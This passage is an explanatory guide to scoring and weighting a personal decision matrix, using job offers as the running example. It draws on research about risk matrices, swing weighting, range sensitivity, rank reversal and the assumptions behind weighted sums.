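The person can also check a pay curve by working out how much pay a point of interest is worth. With weights of 0.3 for interest and 0.4 for pay, a point of interest is worth three quarters of a point of pay. That is $6,750 a year near the bottom of the pay scale, where a point of pay is $9,000, and $18,000 near the top, where a point is $24,000. If either amount seems absurd, the curve or the weights need changing.

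### Writing down what each score means

Criteria such as interest and colleagues have no natural unit, but you can still compare improvements. For a house, Morton suggests imagining that you live in the outermost of three zones and wake up to find that the house has moved to the centre. You then imagine that it has moved only to the middle zone, and ask how much of that happiness you would feel. If the answer is two thirds, the middle zone scores 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. As a check, moving from the outer zone to the middle should feel twice as good as moving from the middle to the centre. For people who dislike putting numbers on feelings, Morton describes MACBETH, in which they rate differences in words from "very weak" to "extreme" and software finds scores that fit.

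Once the person knows what the levels are worth, they should write a description of each, known as an anchor. The New Zealand Government's *Using risk scales and matrices* warns that labels such as high, medium and low don't tell people enough to assign a rating accurately. Vague descriptions have the same problem. Krisper points to a car-safety standard in which one level of exposure to a hazard is "a few times per year" and the next is "once a month or more often", so it is unclear which level covers six times a year.

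Clearly defined anchors can still be only ordinal, meaning that they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) uses severity levels from Britain's National Health Service. An injury that adds 1 to 3 days to a hospital stay is low severity, 4 to 15 days is medium, and more than 15 days is high. Two nurses would probably give an injury the same rating, but the definitions don't make the increase in harm from low to medium equal to the increase from medium to high.

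For a personal matrix, the anchors should describe something the person can find out, with steps that are equally good. For the interest of the work they might be:

| Score | Time spent on work the person would choose to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none |
| 2 | About half a day a week |
| 3 | About one day a week |
| 4 | About two days a week |
| 5 | Four days a week or more |

The gaps in days get wider because this person thinks the first interesting day matters most. To score Job B, they can ask someone on the team to describe last week's work. Without the anchors, the score would mostly reflect how enthusiastic the interviewer sounded.

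### Evidence from risk matrices

Most research on coarse scoring concerns risk matrices, which organisations use to decide which hazards to deal with first. Users rate each hazard on likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and combine the ratings into a score or a colour such as green or red. The findings don't carry over directly to decision matrices, because risk matrices usually multiply ratings and decision matrices add them. But both use the same kind of ratings, and researchers can sometimes check a risk matrix's results against the actual likelihood times severity.

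Krisper gives an example of such a check, in which a car leaks half a litre of oil a week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On the scales he describes, the car scores 2 for leak size and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane scores 4 and 1, which multiply to 4. So the car ranks as the greater risk, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Part of the reason is that the top category for size starts at 10 litres, so a 100-litre leak scores no higher than an 11-litre one. This is called range compression, and an open-ended top score for pay would have the same effect.

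Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Pickering (2010), in *Risk matrices*, shows where such a figure comes from. In a five-by-five matrix that meets Cox's conditions for consistency, 3 of the 25 cells are in the top category and 17 are in the bottom one. Only a pair with one hazard in each of these categories is certain to be in the right order. The chance of drawing the top-category hazard first and the bottom-category one second is 3/25 × 17/25, or about 8%. Allowing either order doubles this to about 16%, which is still low. Other pairs may also be in the right order, but their categories don't guarantee it.

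Cox also showed that matrices can do worse than chance when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high above 0.5. A hazard at 0.375 on both gets a low rating, and its true risk is 0.375 × 0.375, or 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 gets a medium rating, but its true risk is only 0.035. Every hazard rated medium in this example is a smaller risk than every hazard rated low.

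Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, at −0.81, as Cox's argument requires. Range compression was severe, since infections in the low category differed in risk by a factor of 1,000. But the infections rated medium were riskier than those rated low, and a reversal appeared only when the researchers generated extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using risk matrices, with caution, to inform decisions but not to make them. One small set of hazards, with severities that were themselves judgements, can't show how common reversals are in general, but it suggests that Cox's worst case is rarer than his mathematics might suggest.

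When ratings are multiplied, the ranking can depend on whether a higher number means a worse or a milder risk. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the oil-industry journal JPT of work by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, covers 30 papers that recommended risk matrices. In 25 of them a higher number meant a worse risk, and in the other five it meant a milder one. If 5 is worst, a hazard rated 3 and 3 scores 9 and outranks one rated 5 and 1, which scores 5. If 1 is worst, the second hazard is rated 1 and 5 instead. The scores are still 9 and 5, but now the lower score is more serious. Sums don't have this problem, because reversing a scale leaves its gaps unchanged. Thomas and his colleagues also found that small changes to the category boundaries could reorder the risks, which can happen with sums too.

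In a randomised experiment reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), 1,273 people in Britain compared flood risks on scales where each level was five times as great as the one below. Everyone was told this, but some saw the levels labelled 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Those who saw 1 to 5 answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly, against 10.4 for the others. The difference remained when the researchers left out questions whose answers people could read directly from the 1 to 625 labels. The 1 to 5 labels seem to have led many people to treat the steps as equal. People who use 1 to 5 for unequal steps in their own matrix may well make the same mistake.

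The result about negative correlation is the most relevant one for a shortlist of jobs. Jobs that are worse on everything have usually been dropped already, so the remaining ones tend to be better on some criteria and worse on others, with totals close together. Rounding can then decide the winner. For example, two jobs with true levels of (4.4, 2.4) and (3.6, 3.2) on two equally weighted criteria tie at 6.8, but rounding each score to a whole point gives them totals of 6 and 7.

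Krisper would replace ordinal ratings with real quantities and ranges of uncertainty. That is good advice for pay and the commute, but less helpful for colleagues, where there is no real quantity to use. His objection that ordinal numbers can't be added is also much weaker once the person has chosen anchors with equal steps between them.

### Whether finer scores add false precision

One argument for a coarse scale is that nobody can judge colleagues precisely enough to justify a score of 3.4, so finer scales only make guesses look like measurements. Research on questionnaires gives this some support. In University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Leonard Simms says that six response options appear to be enough and doubts that more would help much. He also prefers an even number, because a middle option lets people avoid answering. In a decision matrix, a 3 can likewise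 mean either "average" or "no idea".

Forecasting research, however, supports finer scales. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of geopolitical events into broader categories that matched common verbal expressions of probability, and the rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that scales with too few categories lost information, especially from the most accurate forecasters. But someone who scores jobs once every few years, and never learns how the rejected ones would have turned out, may not be able to judge as finely.

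If a person's judgement of a score is typically off by a full point, rounding to whole points raises the standard deviation of the error from 1 to only 1.04, so finer steps would gain almost nothing. If they know the figure exactly, as with a salary, rounding is the only error, and there is no reason to accept it. It therefore makes sense to score pay and the commute to decimals with value functions, and to score interest and colleagues in whole or half points.

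Scoring pay and the commute exactly reduces the standard deviation that rounding adds to the gap between the jobs from 0.22 to 0.15, and scoring interest and colleagues in half points would reduce it to 0.07. Job B leads by 0.17 on the revised scores. But if the person's judgements of interest and colleagues are each off by about 0.7 of a point, that alone gives the gap a standard deviation of 0.36. Talking to each team again would therefore help the person choose more than adding another decimal place to the scores.

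## Setting weights that match the range of the options

The weights in the job example, from 0.4 for pay down to 0.1 for the commute, came from a general sense of each criterion's importance. Most worksheets ask for weights this way. But someone can feel strongly that pay matters without having a dollar amount in mind, and the totals depend on how many dollars each point of pay represents.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

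With equal dollar steps, a pay score of 1 meant $30,000 and a 5 meant $90,000, so each point stood for $15,000. Suppose the person instead gives a 1 to the worst salary on offer, $60,000, and a 5 to the best, $90,000. Each point now stands for $7,500. If the weight on pay stays at 0.4, every dollar counts twice as much as before.

| | Pay score ($30,000 to $90,000) | Total | Pay score ($60,000 to $90,000) | Total |
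|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| **Job B** | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| **Job C** | 4 | 3.3 | 3 | 2.9 |

Job B drops from a close second to last, although the jobs are the same and the person's opinion about pay hasn't changed. So a person can't say definitely how important pay is without knowing which salaries are being compared. Morton likens scores on different criteria to prices in different currencies, with the weights as the exchange rates. A weight on pay is therefore no use to someone who doesn't know which salaries the scores stand for.

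Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes twelve mistakes that people often make when deciding how much they must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. "Pay matters more than interest" is not a value trade-off in this sense, because it gives no amounts. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, notes that Keeney called failing to adjust enough for the range "the most common critical mistake" in an earlier book. Morton gives the example of asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important. Nobody can answer that as it stands, but people can say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call direct questions about importance meaningless and say they refuse to answer them.

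### How a $200 difference can decide the purchase of a car

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what can happen when weights ignore the range of the options. A buyer choosing between three cars that cost almost the same gives price a weight of 0.7. The buyer then scores each criterion on a local scale, where the worst car on the list gets 0 and the best gets 10.

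| | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 0.7 | $16,100 → 0 | $16,000 → 5 | $15,900 → 10 |
| **Miles per gallon** | 0.1 | 26 → 10 | 23 → 2.5 | 22 → 0 |
| **Performance (0 to 10)** | 0.1 | 8 → 10 | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| **Style (0 to 10)** | 0.1 | 7 → 10 | 5 → 3.3 | 4 → 0 |
| **Total** | | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

The Cavalier wins easily, although it is only $200 cheaper than the Accord and is worst or joint worst on everything else. (The paper prints the Accord's total as 0.3, but its figures add up to 3.0.) The buyer probably had the whole range of car prices in mind when choosing a price weight of 0.7, but the local scale applied it to a difference of $200.

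A global scale avoids this by using fixed reference points chosen independently of the list. Monat suggests asking the buyer which price would deserve a 10 and which a 0. Suppose the buyer answers $12,000 and $20,000, and for fuel economy chooses 35 and 12 miles per gallon. Performance and style are already scored on a general scale from 0 to 10, so those scores can stay as they are.

| | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
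|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price** | 0.7 | 4.88 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| **Miles per gallon** | 0.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| **Performance** | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| **Style** | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.92 |

Now the Accord wins and the Cavalier comes last. Monat's corrected table also puts the Accord first, but it changes the weights and leaves performance and style on local scales. The table above changes only the scales, so it shows their effect alone.

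The buyer could also keep the local scales and shrink the weights. If value rises in a straight line along each scale, the right adjustment is

new weight = old weight × (range on the list ÷ range of the global scale),

after which the buyer divides by the sum so that the weights add up to 1 again. For price this gives 0.7 × 200 ÷ 8,000, or 0.0175, and after dividing by the sum the weight is about 0.18. Performance and style rise to about 0.32 each, because the cars differ a lot on them. The totals become 8.2 for the Accord, 2.4 for the Saturn and 1.8 for the Cavalier. They look different from the totals on the global scales, but the order is the same, and so are the relative sizes of the gaps.

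The two remedies are therefore mathematically equivalent. Which one to use depends on whether people are more accurate at judging the differences between the options in front of them or at judging what counts as good and bad in general.

### Swing weighting on the job offers

Decision analysts usually ask about the differences between the options. In swing weighting, the person compares the improvements ("swings") from the worst to the best level of each criterion. For the three job offers, the person first writes down the worst and best levels of each criterion, using the anchors from the scoring stage. They then imagine a job with the worst level of everything, which pays $60,000, has half a day of interesting work a week, scores 3 for colleagues and is 70 minutes from home.

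Morton suggests imagining a fairy godmother who will grant some wishes but isn't sure how many, so you have to rank them. Each wish moves one criterion from its worst level to its best. Suppose a person would wish first for more interesting work, then for better pay, then for a shorter commute and finally for better colleagues. They give the first wish 100 points and score the others in proportion, so if the raise is worth 80% as much to them as the more interesting work, it gets 80. If the four scores add up to 250, dividing each by 250 gives the weights.

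| Criterion | Worst offer | Best offer | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interest** | Half a day a week | Two days a week | 100 | 0.40 |
| **Pay** | $60,000 | $90,000 | 80 | 0.32 |
| **Commute** | 70 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 | 0.16 |
| **Colleagues** | 3 | 4 | 30 | 0.12 |

These weights go with local scales, on which the worst offer on each criterion scores 0 and the best scores 100. Job A has the best pay and commute but the least interesting work and the worst colleagues, so its total is 32 + 16 = 48. Job B has the most interesting work and the best colleagues, and it scores 58 on the commute curve, so its total is 40 + 12 + 9 = 61. Job C gets 37. Job A would win only if the raise from $60,000 to $90,000 were worth more than about 113 points to the person, compared with 100 for the extra day and a half of interesting work.

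The person can also convert the points into weights for the 1-to-5 scales. The options span about 1.4 units on the pay scale, 2 each on interest and the commute, and 1 on colleagues. Dividing each swing's points by its span, then dividing each result by the sum of the results, gives weights of about 0.37 for pay, 0.32 for interest, 0.19 for colleagues and 0.13 for the commute. With these weights, Job B scores 3.79 and Job A scores 3.58. The original weights were close to these, though slightly too low for the commute.

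The starting point of a comparison can affect the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Morton and Fasolo describe, people chose between a job with less social contact and a shorter commute and one with more contact and a longer commute. Among people told that their present job had a very short commute but left them isolated, 70% chose the job with the shorter commute, compared with 33% of those told that their present job was very sociable but far from home. People seem to dislike losing something they have more than they like gaining the same thing. Someone with an easy commute should therefore start from the imaginary worst job, since otherwise they may treat longer commutes as losses and give commuting too much weight.

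People can also feel uncomfortable giving a low weight to something important. If all three offices were equally safe, safety would get a weight of zero, however much the person cares about it. Morton suggests calling the number the weight of the swing, which makes it clearer that a low weight doesn't measure how much the person values safety itself.

### Checking the weights with trade-offs

A person can check swing weights by finding two jobs that they like equally, a method called trade-off weighting. Suppose one job pays $60,000 and is 30 minutes from home, and an otherwise identical job is 70 minutes away. The person decides what the distant job would have to pay to be just as good. In the table, the commute swing is worth 40 points and the pay swing 80, so the answer should be the salary halfway up the value curve between $60,000 and $90,000, which is about $73,500. If the person answers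 $66,000, that implies the commute swing is worth only about 22 points, and the person needs to revise either that salary or the weights.

Another check is to compare groups of swings, a method that *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) attributes to an earlier textbook. The person might ask whether they would rather improve both pay and the commute, or both interest and colleagues. The second pair has slightly more points, 130 to 120. If they would much rather have the raise and the short commute, the points are wrong.

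Parnell and Trainor's method is a grid with importance along the top and variation across the options down the side. A criterion that is important and varies widely goes in one corner, and one that is unimportant and varies little goes in the opposite corner. The main rule is that if one criterion is at least as important as another and varies at least as much, its weight can't be lower. They developed the grid partly because their students at West Point, the US military academy, would say they understood swing weights and then go back to weighting by importance. The grid is a useful check for anyone who suspects they are doing the same.

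### How well people adjust for the range

Researchers have measured how far people's weights move when the range changes. The usual measure is the range sensitivity index, which is 0 if the weights don't move at all and 1 if they move as far as they should. It uses the odds of a weight, which are the weight divided by one minus the weight:

index = (odds of the weight given − odds of the unadjusted weight) ÷ (odds of the correct weight − odds of the unadjusted weight).

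In the car example, the unadjusted weight on price is 0.7 (odds of 2.33), and the correct weight for local scales is about 0.18 (odds of 0.23). If a buyer lowers the weight only to 0.507 (odds of 1.03), the index is (1.03 − 2.33) ÷ (0.23 − 2.33), or 0.62.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. In one task, described by Baron, people weighted a starting salary range of $25,000 to $35,000 against a vacation range of either 5 to 25 days or 10 to 20 days. The first vacation range is twice as wide, so its weight relative to salary should be about twice as large. The weight didn't rise when people stated how important each range was. It came closer to doubling when they judged the ratio of the two swings from worst to best, or when they lowered the top salary until the two swings were equally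 good. Monat gives the range sensitivity index for each method.

| Method | Range sensitivity index in Fischer's experiments |
|---|---|
| **Trade-off weighting** | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| **Swing weighting** | 0.62 |
| **Direct importance** | 0.12 |

The trade-off method has its own bias, since it gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did. Other studies found that people adjusted their weights less to the range of the options. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found hardly any adjustment in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, according to Monat. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found an average adjustment index of 0.34 in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*.

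Monat concludes that swing weights aren't reliable enough to be used with local scales, because even an index of 0.62 leaves the Cavalier in first place. But the example is close to the worst possible case. The Cavalier scores 10 on price and 0 on everything else, while the Accord scores 0 on price and 10 on everything else, so the Cavalier wins whenever the weight on price is above one half. Starting from a weight of 0.7, the buyer needs an index of about 0.63 to bring it below one half. Starting from 0.6, an index of about 0.37 would be enough, and at 0.5 or less the Cavalier could not win even without adjustment. Swing weights are risky mainly when one criterion dominates and the options hardly differ on it.

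Part of the difficulty seems to be that people are not very sensitive to quantities. Baron cites a study in which people were willing to pay only about 20% more for a safety device that prevented 12 road injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. Letting people choose the amounts on both sides can reduce this insensitivity. Baron and a colleague found that answers were more consistent when people made up two equally large improvements than when they had to match a given one. For the job offers, the person could fill in both blanks in "a raise from $60,000 to ___ is as good as cutting the commute from 70 minutes to ___".

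### Inferring weights from choices

Another approach is not to ask about weights at all. The person rates perhaps twenty imaginary jobs as wholes, from 0 to 100, and a regression finds the weights whose totals come closest to the ratings. If rating whole jobs is too hard, they can look at pairs and pick the one they prefer. A logistic regression then assumes that the chance of choosing one job over another is

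1 ÷ (1 + e^−d),

where d is the first job's total minus the second's, and finds the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely. The imaginary jobs need to mix the criteria thoroughly. If every well-paid job on the list is also interesting, the regression can't tell which of the two the person was responding to.

Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights from a regression adjusted to the range better than weights from direct ratio judgements, but still not enough. Baron is less optimistic. In his experiments with Jane Beattie, the rate at which people exchanged one criterion for another mostly stayed the same when the range changed. It should stay the same, because the value of a dollar shouldn't depend on which other salaries are on the list. Only the weight on the whole range should change, so these experiments aren't evidence that people fail to adjust for the range, although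 Monat lists them as such. Later studies by other researchers did find that the range affected the rate, even for something as simple as an apartment's distance from campus.

Baron also found that people judge savings in proportion to the price. In an online experiment with 53 people, the answers implied that saving an hour's travel was worth about $16 when buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television, although an hour should be worth the same in both cases. Imaginary jobs should therefore have salaries close to those of the real offers, or the regression may estimate a rate of exchange that doesn't apply to the real offers.

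Inferred weights also reflect the person's habits in judging whole jobs, which a matrix is partly meant to avoid, so it is probably best to treat them as a second opinion. If the regression gives pay a weight of 0.5 and the swing questions give 0.32, the person can look at the imaginary jobs on which the two sets of weights disagree and decide which answer they stand by. Baron reports a study of health judgements in which people raised no serious objections when researchers asked them to resolve such conflicts, and the different measures were more likely to agree afterwards.

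### Whether global scales work better than swing weights

Monat recommends global scales with ordinary importance weights because people already think this way. When 42 people rated the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, 88% said they had compared them with other restaurants they knew. Monat also argues that statements about importance are meaningful. Someone who says that saving lives is ten times as important as saving money probably has some range of lives and money in mind, and would object if asked about trillions of dollars for one life. This is plausible, but Monat acknowledges that nobody has confirmed it yet.

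To compare the two methods, Monat presented the three cars again, now priced at $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100, to 42 students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. For one method, participants named the best and worst prices and fuel economy they could imagine, and weighted the criteria by importance. For the other, they gave swing weights for the same cars. Two later experiments used televisions and electric guitars. The table shows how often each method agreed with the ranking that Monat considered correct.

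| | Global scales, importance weights | Local scales, swing weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Cars: right winner** | 100% | 98% |
| **Cars: second above third** | 100% | 86% |
| **Televisions: right winner** | 100% | 100% |
| **Televisions: second above third** | 100% | 77% |
| **Guitars: right winner** | 100% | 100% |
| **Guitars: second above third** | 98% | 95% |

Both methods nearly always picked the right winner. For the cars, one person accounted for the difference between 98% and 100%. Global scales did better only at ordering the two losing options, and only for the cars and televisions.

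Monat acknowledges that the experiments were designed around cases where local scales might do badly because the options hardly differ on one heavily weighted criterion. Global scales are almost certain to do well in such cases. The average person's global price scale ran from $18,000 to $31,000, so the $100 difference between the Saturn and the Cavalier was worth less than a tenth of a point out of 10. The Saturn was a full point better on style, so the Cavalier could have beaten it only if price had more than 13 times the weight of style. None of the experiments tested options that were far apart on price, where a badly chosen global scale would do the most harm.

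A minority of participants seem to have answered the importance question when they were asked the swing question. Where the two methods disagreed about the cars, the median swing weight on price was 0.33, almost the same as the median importance weight of 0.36. Where they agreed, the median swing weight was 0.11 and the median importance weight was 0.32. Participants also found importance weights easier, and 67% preferred them, compared with 21% who preferred swing weights.

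Global scales have a similar weakness, because people choose different ends for them. Participants' worst imaginable price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and their best from $10,000 to $22,000. At least one person's worst price was below the price of every car on offer, which would give all three cars price scores below zero. The ends also affect what a weight means. With the same weight on price, a dollar counts almost four times as much on a scale from $18,000 to $31,000 as on one from $10,000 to $60,000. A person who doesn't consider the ends when setting the weight has the original problem again.

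A person can combine the two methods by keeping the global scales and asking the swing question about their ends. For pay and interest, they would compare a raise from $30,000 to $90,000 with going from almost no interesting work to four days of it a week. The resulting weights can be applied directly to the 1-to-5 scores. Monat doubts this approach because it seems to correct for the range twice, but that happens only if the person takes weights from the swings between the listed options and applies them to the global scores without converting them. Morton and Fasolo report that some analysts expect the two kinds of weight to agree closely if the scales run from a "neutral" level to a "good" one, but they knew of no direct test.

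If the list of options is final, local scales with swing weights are simple and keep the questions concrete. If offers are still arriving, global scales are safer. In either case, the person should check for heavily weighted criteria on which the options are almost the same, and ask whether they would really give up the other advantages for so small a difference.

### How a new option can change the winner

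Local scales cause another problem when the list of options changes. Suppose the person converts the original whole-number scores to local scales from 0 to 1 and keeps the weights at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Job B wins by 0.55 to 0.50. The person then adds Job D, which scores the same as Job B on pay and the commute but worse on interest (3 against 4) and colleagues (1 against 4), so there is no reason to choose it over Job B.

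| | Pay | Interest | Colleagues | Commute | Total before Job D | Total with Job D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| **Job B** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| **Job C** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| **Job D** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | | 0.20 |

Job A now wins. Before Job D arrived, the scores for colleagues ran from 3 to 4, so Job A got nothing for its 3. With Job D on the list they run from 1 to 4, and Job A's 3 gets two thirds of the weight. Job B's advantage on colleagues fell from 0.2 to 0.07, although neither team has changed. The person could prevent this by repeating the swing questions, since colleagues should get a larger weight when the range is wider. On the 1-to-5 scales, adding Job D doesn't change the other jobs' totals.

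Many spreadsheet users normalise with z-scores instead, which show how many standard deviations a figure is above or below the list's average. This can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a donor compares three malaria charities that save 30, 25 and 20 lives per $100,000. Their evidence scores, out of 10, are 6, 6 and 7. The donor gives a weight of 0.7 to the z-score for lives saved and 0.3 to the evidence score. The first charity scores highest, with 2.66, and the third scores lowest, with 1.24.

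A friend then mentions a charity that claims, without evidence, to save a life for every $10, or 10,000 lives per $100,000. Next to that figure, 30 and 20 are practically the same, and the z-scores of the first three charities differ by less than 0.003. Their ranking now depends almost entirely on the evidence scores, so the third charity goes from last to first with 1.70, ahead of the other two at 1.40 and the newcomer at 1.21. A claim the donor didn't believe has led them to the least cost-effective of the three serious options. Fixing the ends of the scale would have prevented this, as would leaving the newcomer out, since a claim nobody believes shouldn't be entered at face value.

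Rank reversal is the usual name for a change in the order of two options when another option joins or leaves the list. Decision analysts have criticised the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare options in pairs, for allowing it. Morton cites a 1990 paper by James Dyer that made this criticism. In the original version of the method, the scores on each criterion are shares that add up to 1. Suppose someone cares equally about pay and interest. The Elm job is four times as good as the Oak job on pay, and the Oak job is three times as good on interest. Elm gets 0.80 on pay and 0.25 on interest, while Oak gets 0.20 and 0.75. Elm wins by 0.525 to 0.475.

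Now a third employer makes an offer identical to Elm's. On pay, the two identical jobs get 0.44 each and Oak gets 0.11. On interest, they get 0.20 each and Oak gets 0.60. Oak wins by 0.36 to 0.32, because the copy took part of Elm's share on the criterion where Elm was strong. Dividing each score by the best score on that criterion, instead of by the sum, would keep Elm ahead, since adding a copy doesn't change the best score. A new option could still change the order if it had the best score on some criterion.

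A new option can sometimes be a good reason to reconsider the others. Baron points out that a list can be informative when people don't know what the numbers mean, as with a technical specification for audio equipment. Someone who has always had pleasant colleagues may not realise how much that matters until they meet the team at Job D. They might then raise the weight on colleagues, which would help Job B, or decide that Job A's team deserves a 4. Either change would be reasonable, because they would be making it deliberately and could say why.

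## Adding the scores: when strengths hide a serious flaw

Adding up weighted scores lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on any other. Decision analysts call this compensation. Benjamin Franklin relied on it in a 1772 letter advising the chemist Joseph Priestley on a difficult choice. Franklin would list the reasons for and against over three or four days, then cross out groups of equal weight. If one reason for was worth two against, he crossed out all three, and he decided by what was left. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), which reprints the letter, describes Franklin's approach as perhaps the earliest example of an additive method.

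Suppose Job D had been a more tempting offer, scoring 5 on pay, 1 on interest, 4 on colleagues and 5 on the commute. With the original weights its total is 2.0 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 3.6, level with Job A and ahead of Job B at 3.5. But the person has seen what the work involves and knows they would find it unbearable. Compared with Job A, Job D loses 0.3 on interest and gains 0.2 on colleagues and 0.1 on the commute, so Franklin would have crossed all three out.

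The problem may lie more in the interest score than in adding the scores. On the scale set earlier, a 1 for interest means almost no time on work the person would choose to do, so dull but tolerable work and work that makes them miserable both get a 1. Since 1 is the lowest score, bad work can never lower a job's total by more than 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. The Government Analysis Function's guide lets analysts extend a value function beyond its ends when an option falls outside the expected range. If the person judges that going from dull to unbearable is three times as bad as going from a 2 to a 1, Job D should get −2 for interest. Its total then falls to 2.7, and the person would reject it using an ordinary weighted sum.

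That is the easiest fix, so it's worth trying first. It won't work if the person can't put any number on unbearable work, or if the problem is how the criteria combine.

### What a weighted sum assumes

A weighted sum is valid only if the criteria have mutual preferential independence, which means that how much of one criterion you would give up for some of another doesn't depend on how the option does on the remaining criteria. Smith and Dyer state that with three or more criteria, adding scores can reproduce a person's preferences if and only if this condition holds.

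It probably holds for pay and the commute. Under the swing weights from the previous section, a job paying $73,500 with a 70-minute commute is as good as one paying $60,000 with a 30-minute commute. The person would presumably give the same answer whether the colleagues scored 3 or 4, because pleasant colleagues don't shorten the commute.

Adding the scores fails when two criteria are worth little without each other. Suppose the person is also comparing jobs on free weekends and on living near friends. Either one alone is worth only $2,000 a year to them, since their friends would be a flight away or they would be working every weekend. Having both is worth $10,000. No pair of weights can represent this. The person would choose a job with both over one with neither that pays $9,000 more, so the two weights must add up to more than $9,000. But they would also choose a job with neither over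 one with only one of them if it paid $3,000 more, so each weight must be less than $3,000, and the two must add up to less than $6,000.

*Multi-criteria analysis* makes the same point with a trifle, which people enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, not the total amount. It suggests checking whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for "it depends". If someone is asked "How much pay would you give up for free weekends?" and answers "It depends where I'd be living", their criteria fail this test.

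The usual fix is to merge the two criteria. "Time with friends" could replace both columns, with a 5 for jobs that offer both free weekends and friends nearby, and a score not far above 1 for jobs that offer only one. This works as long as the merged criterion is independent of the others. Merging also makes scoring harder, since the person has to judge combinations.

Refusing to let pay make up for unbearable work is not in itself a violation, since it may mean only that such work deserves a much lower score, like the −2 above.

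### How a balanced option can lose under every set of weights

Job C is a compromise that pays better than Job B and is more interesting than Job A, but no set of weights can do better than tie it for first place. The average of Job A's and Job B's scores is 4, 3, 3.5 and 3.5, which is at least as high as Job C's 4, 3, 3 and 2 on every criterion. Whatever the weights, either Job A or Job B must total at least as much as that average, and therefore at least as much as Job C.

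In *Add or multiply?*, a tutorial for business students, Tofallis (2014) explains that a weighted sum can pass over "reasonable all-rounders" in this way. He cites Pekka Korhonen's hypothetical example of choosing a life partner, where a weighted sum favours people who are outstanding in one respect and poor in another. He also cites an account of a Polish law that required public bodies to be more open about the weights they used to judge tenders. Organisers soon found that they had to take either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

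Much of this problem comes from straight-line scoring, which counts every extra dollar the same. Suppose only pay and interest mattered, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. On the original scores, Job A wins with 3.8, against 3.6 for Job C and 3.4 for Job B. On the curved pay scale, where the first dollars count for more, Job C wins with 3.83, against 3.80 for Job A and 3.78 for Job B. Anyone who suspects that the matrix is unfair to a balanced option should therefore check the value functions before giving up on adding the scores.

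### Minimum requirements

Another way to deal with Job D is to rule it out before scoring anything. An article in The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public, describes the usual procedure, which is to drop any option that fails an essential requirement, a "need", and then score the remaining options on the "wants". The person might require at least half a day a week of interesting work, which corresponds to a score of 2. Job D would then fail and Job A would only just pass.

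Minimums can also restore preferential independence. If living near friends is worth little without free weekends, the person can require free weekends. Every remaining job then has them, so the value of living near friends no longer depends on anything else in the table.

A minimum has to be a requirement the person wouldn't give up for gains elsewhere. One way to check is to imagine a job that fails the requirement but scores 5 on everything else and pays twice as much. If they would take it, the requirement is a strong preference and belongs in the weights. For example, someone who would do boring work for $300,000 a year doesn't have a minimum for how interesting the work is.

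With a minimum, a tiny difference can eliminate an option whatever its other strengths. A minimum salary of $60,000 keeps Job B, which pays exactly that, but a minimum of $61,000 removes it, even though it won on the swing weights. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts thresholds when people set them independently for a recognised reason, such as safety. It warns that people who choose them after seeing how the options score are making a hidden judgement about which criteria matter, perhaps without having thought it through. It recommends thresholds mainly for cutting down a long list, and the weighted sum for choosing among close finalists. For a personal decision, this means having few minimums, writing them down before reading the offers, and setting them at the lowest level the person could live with.

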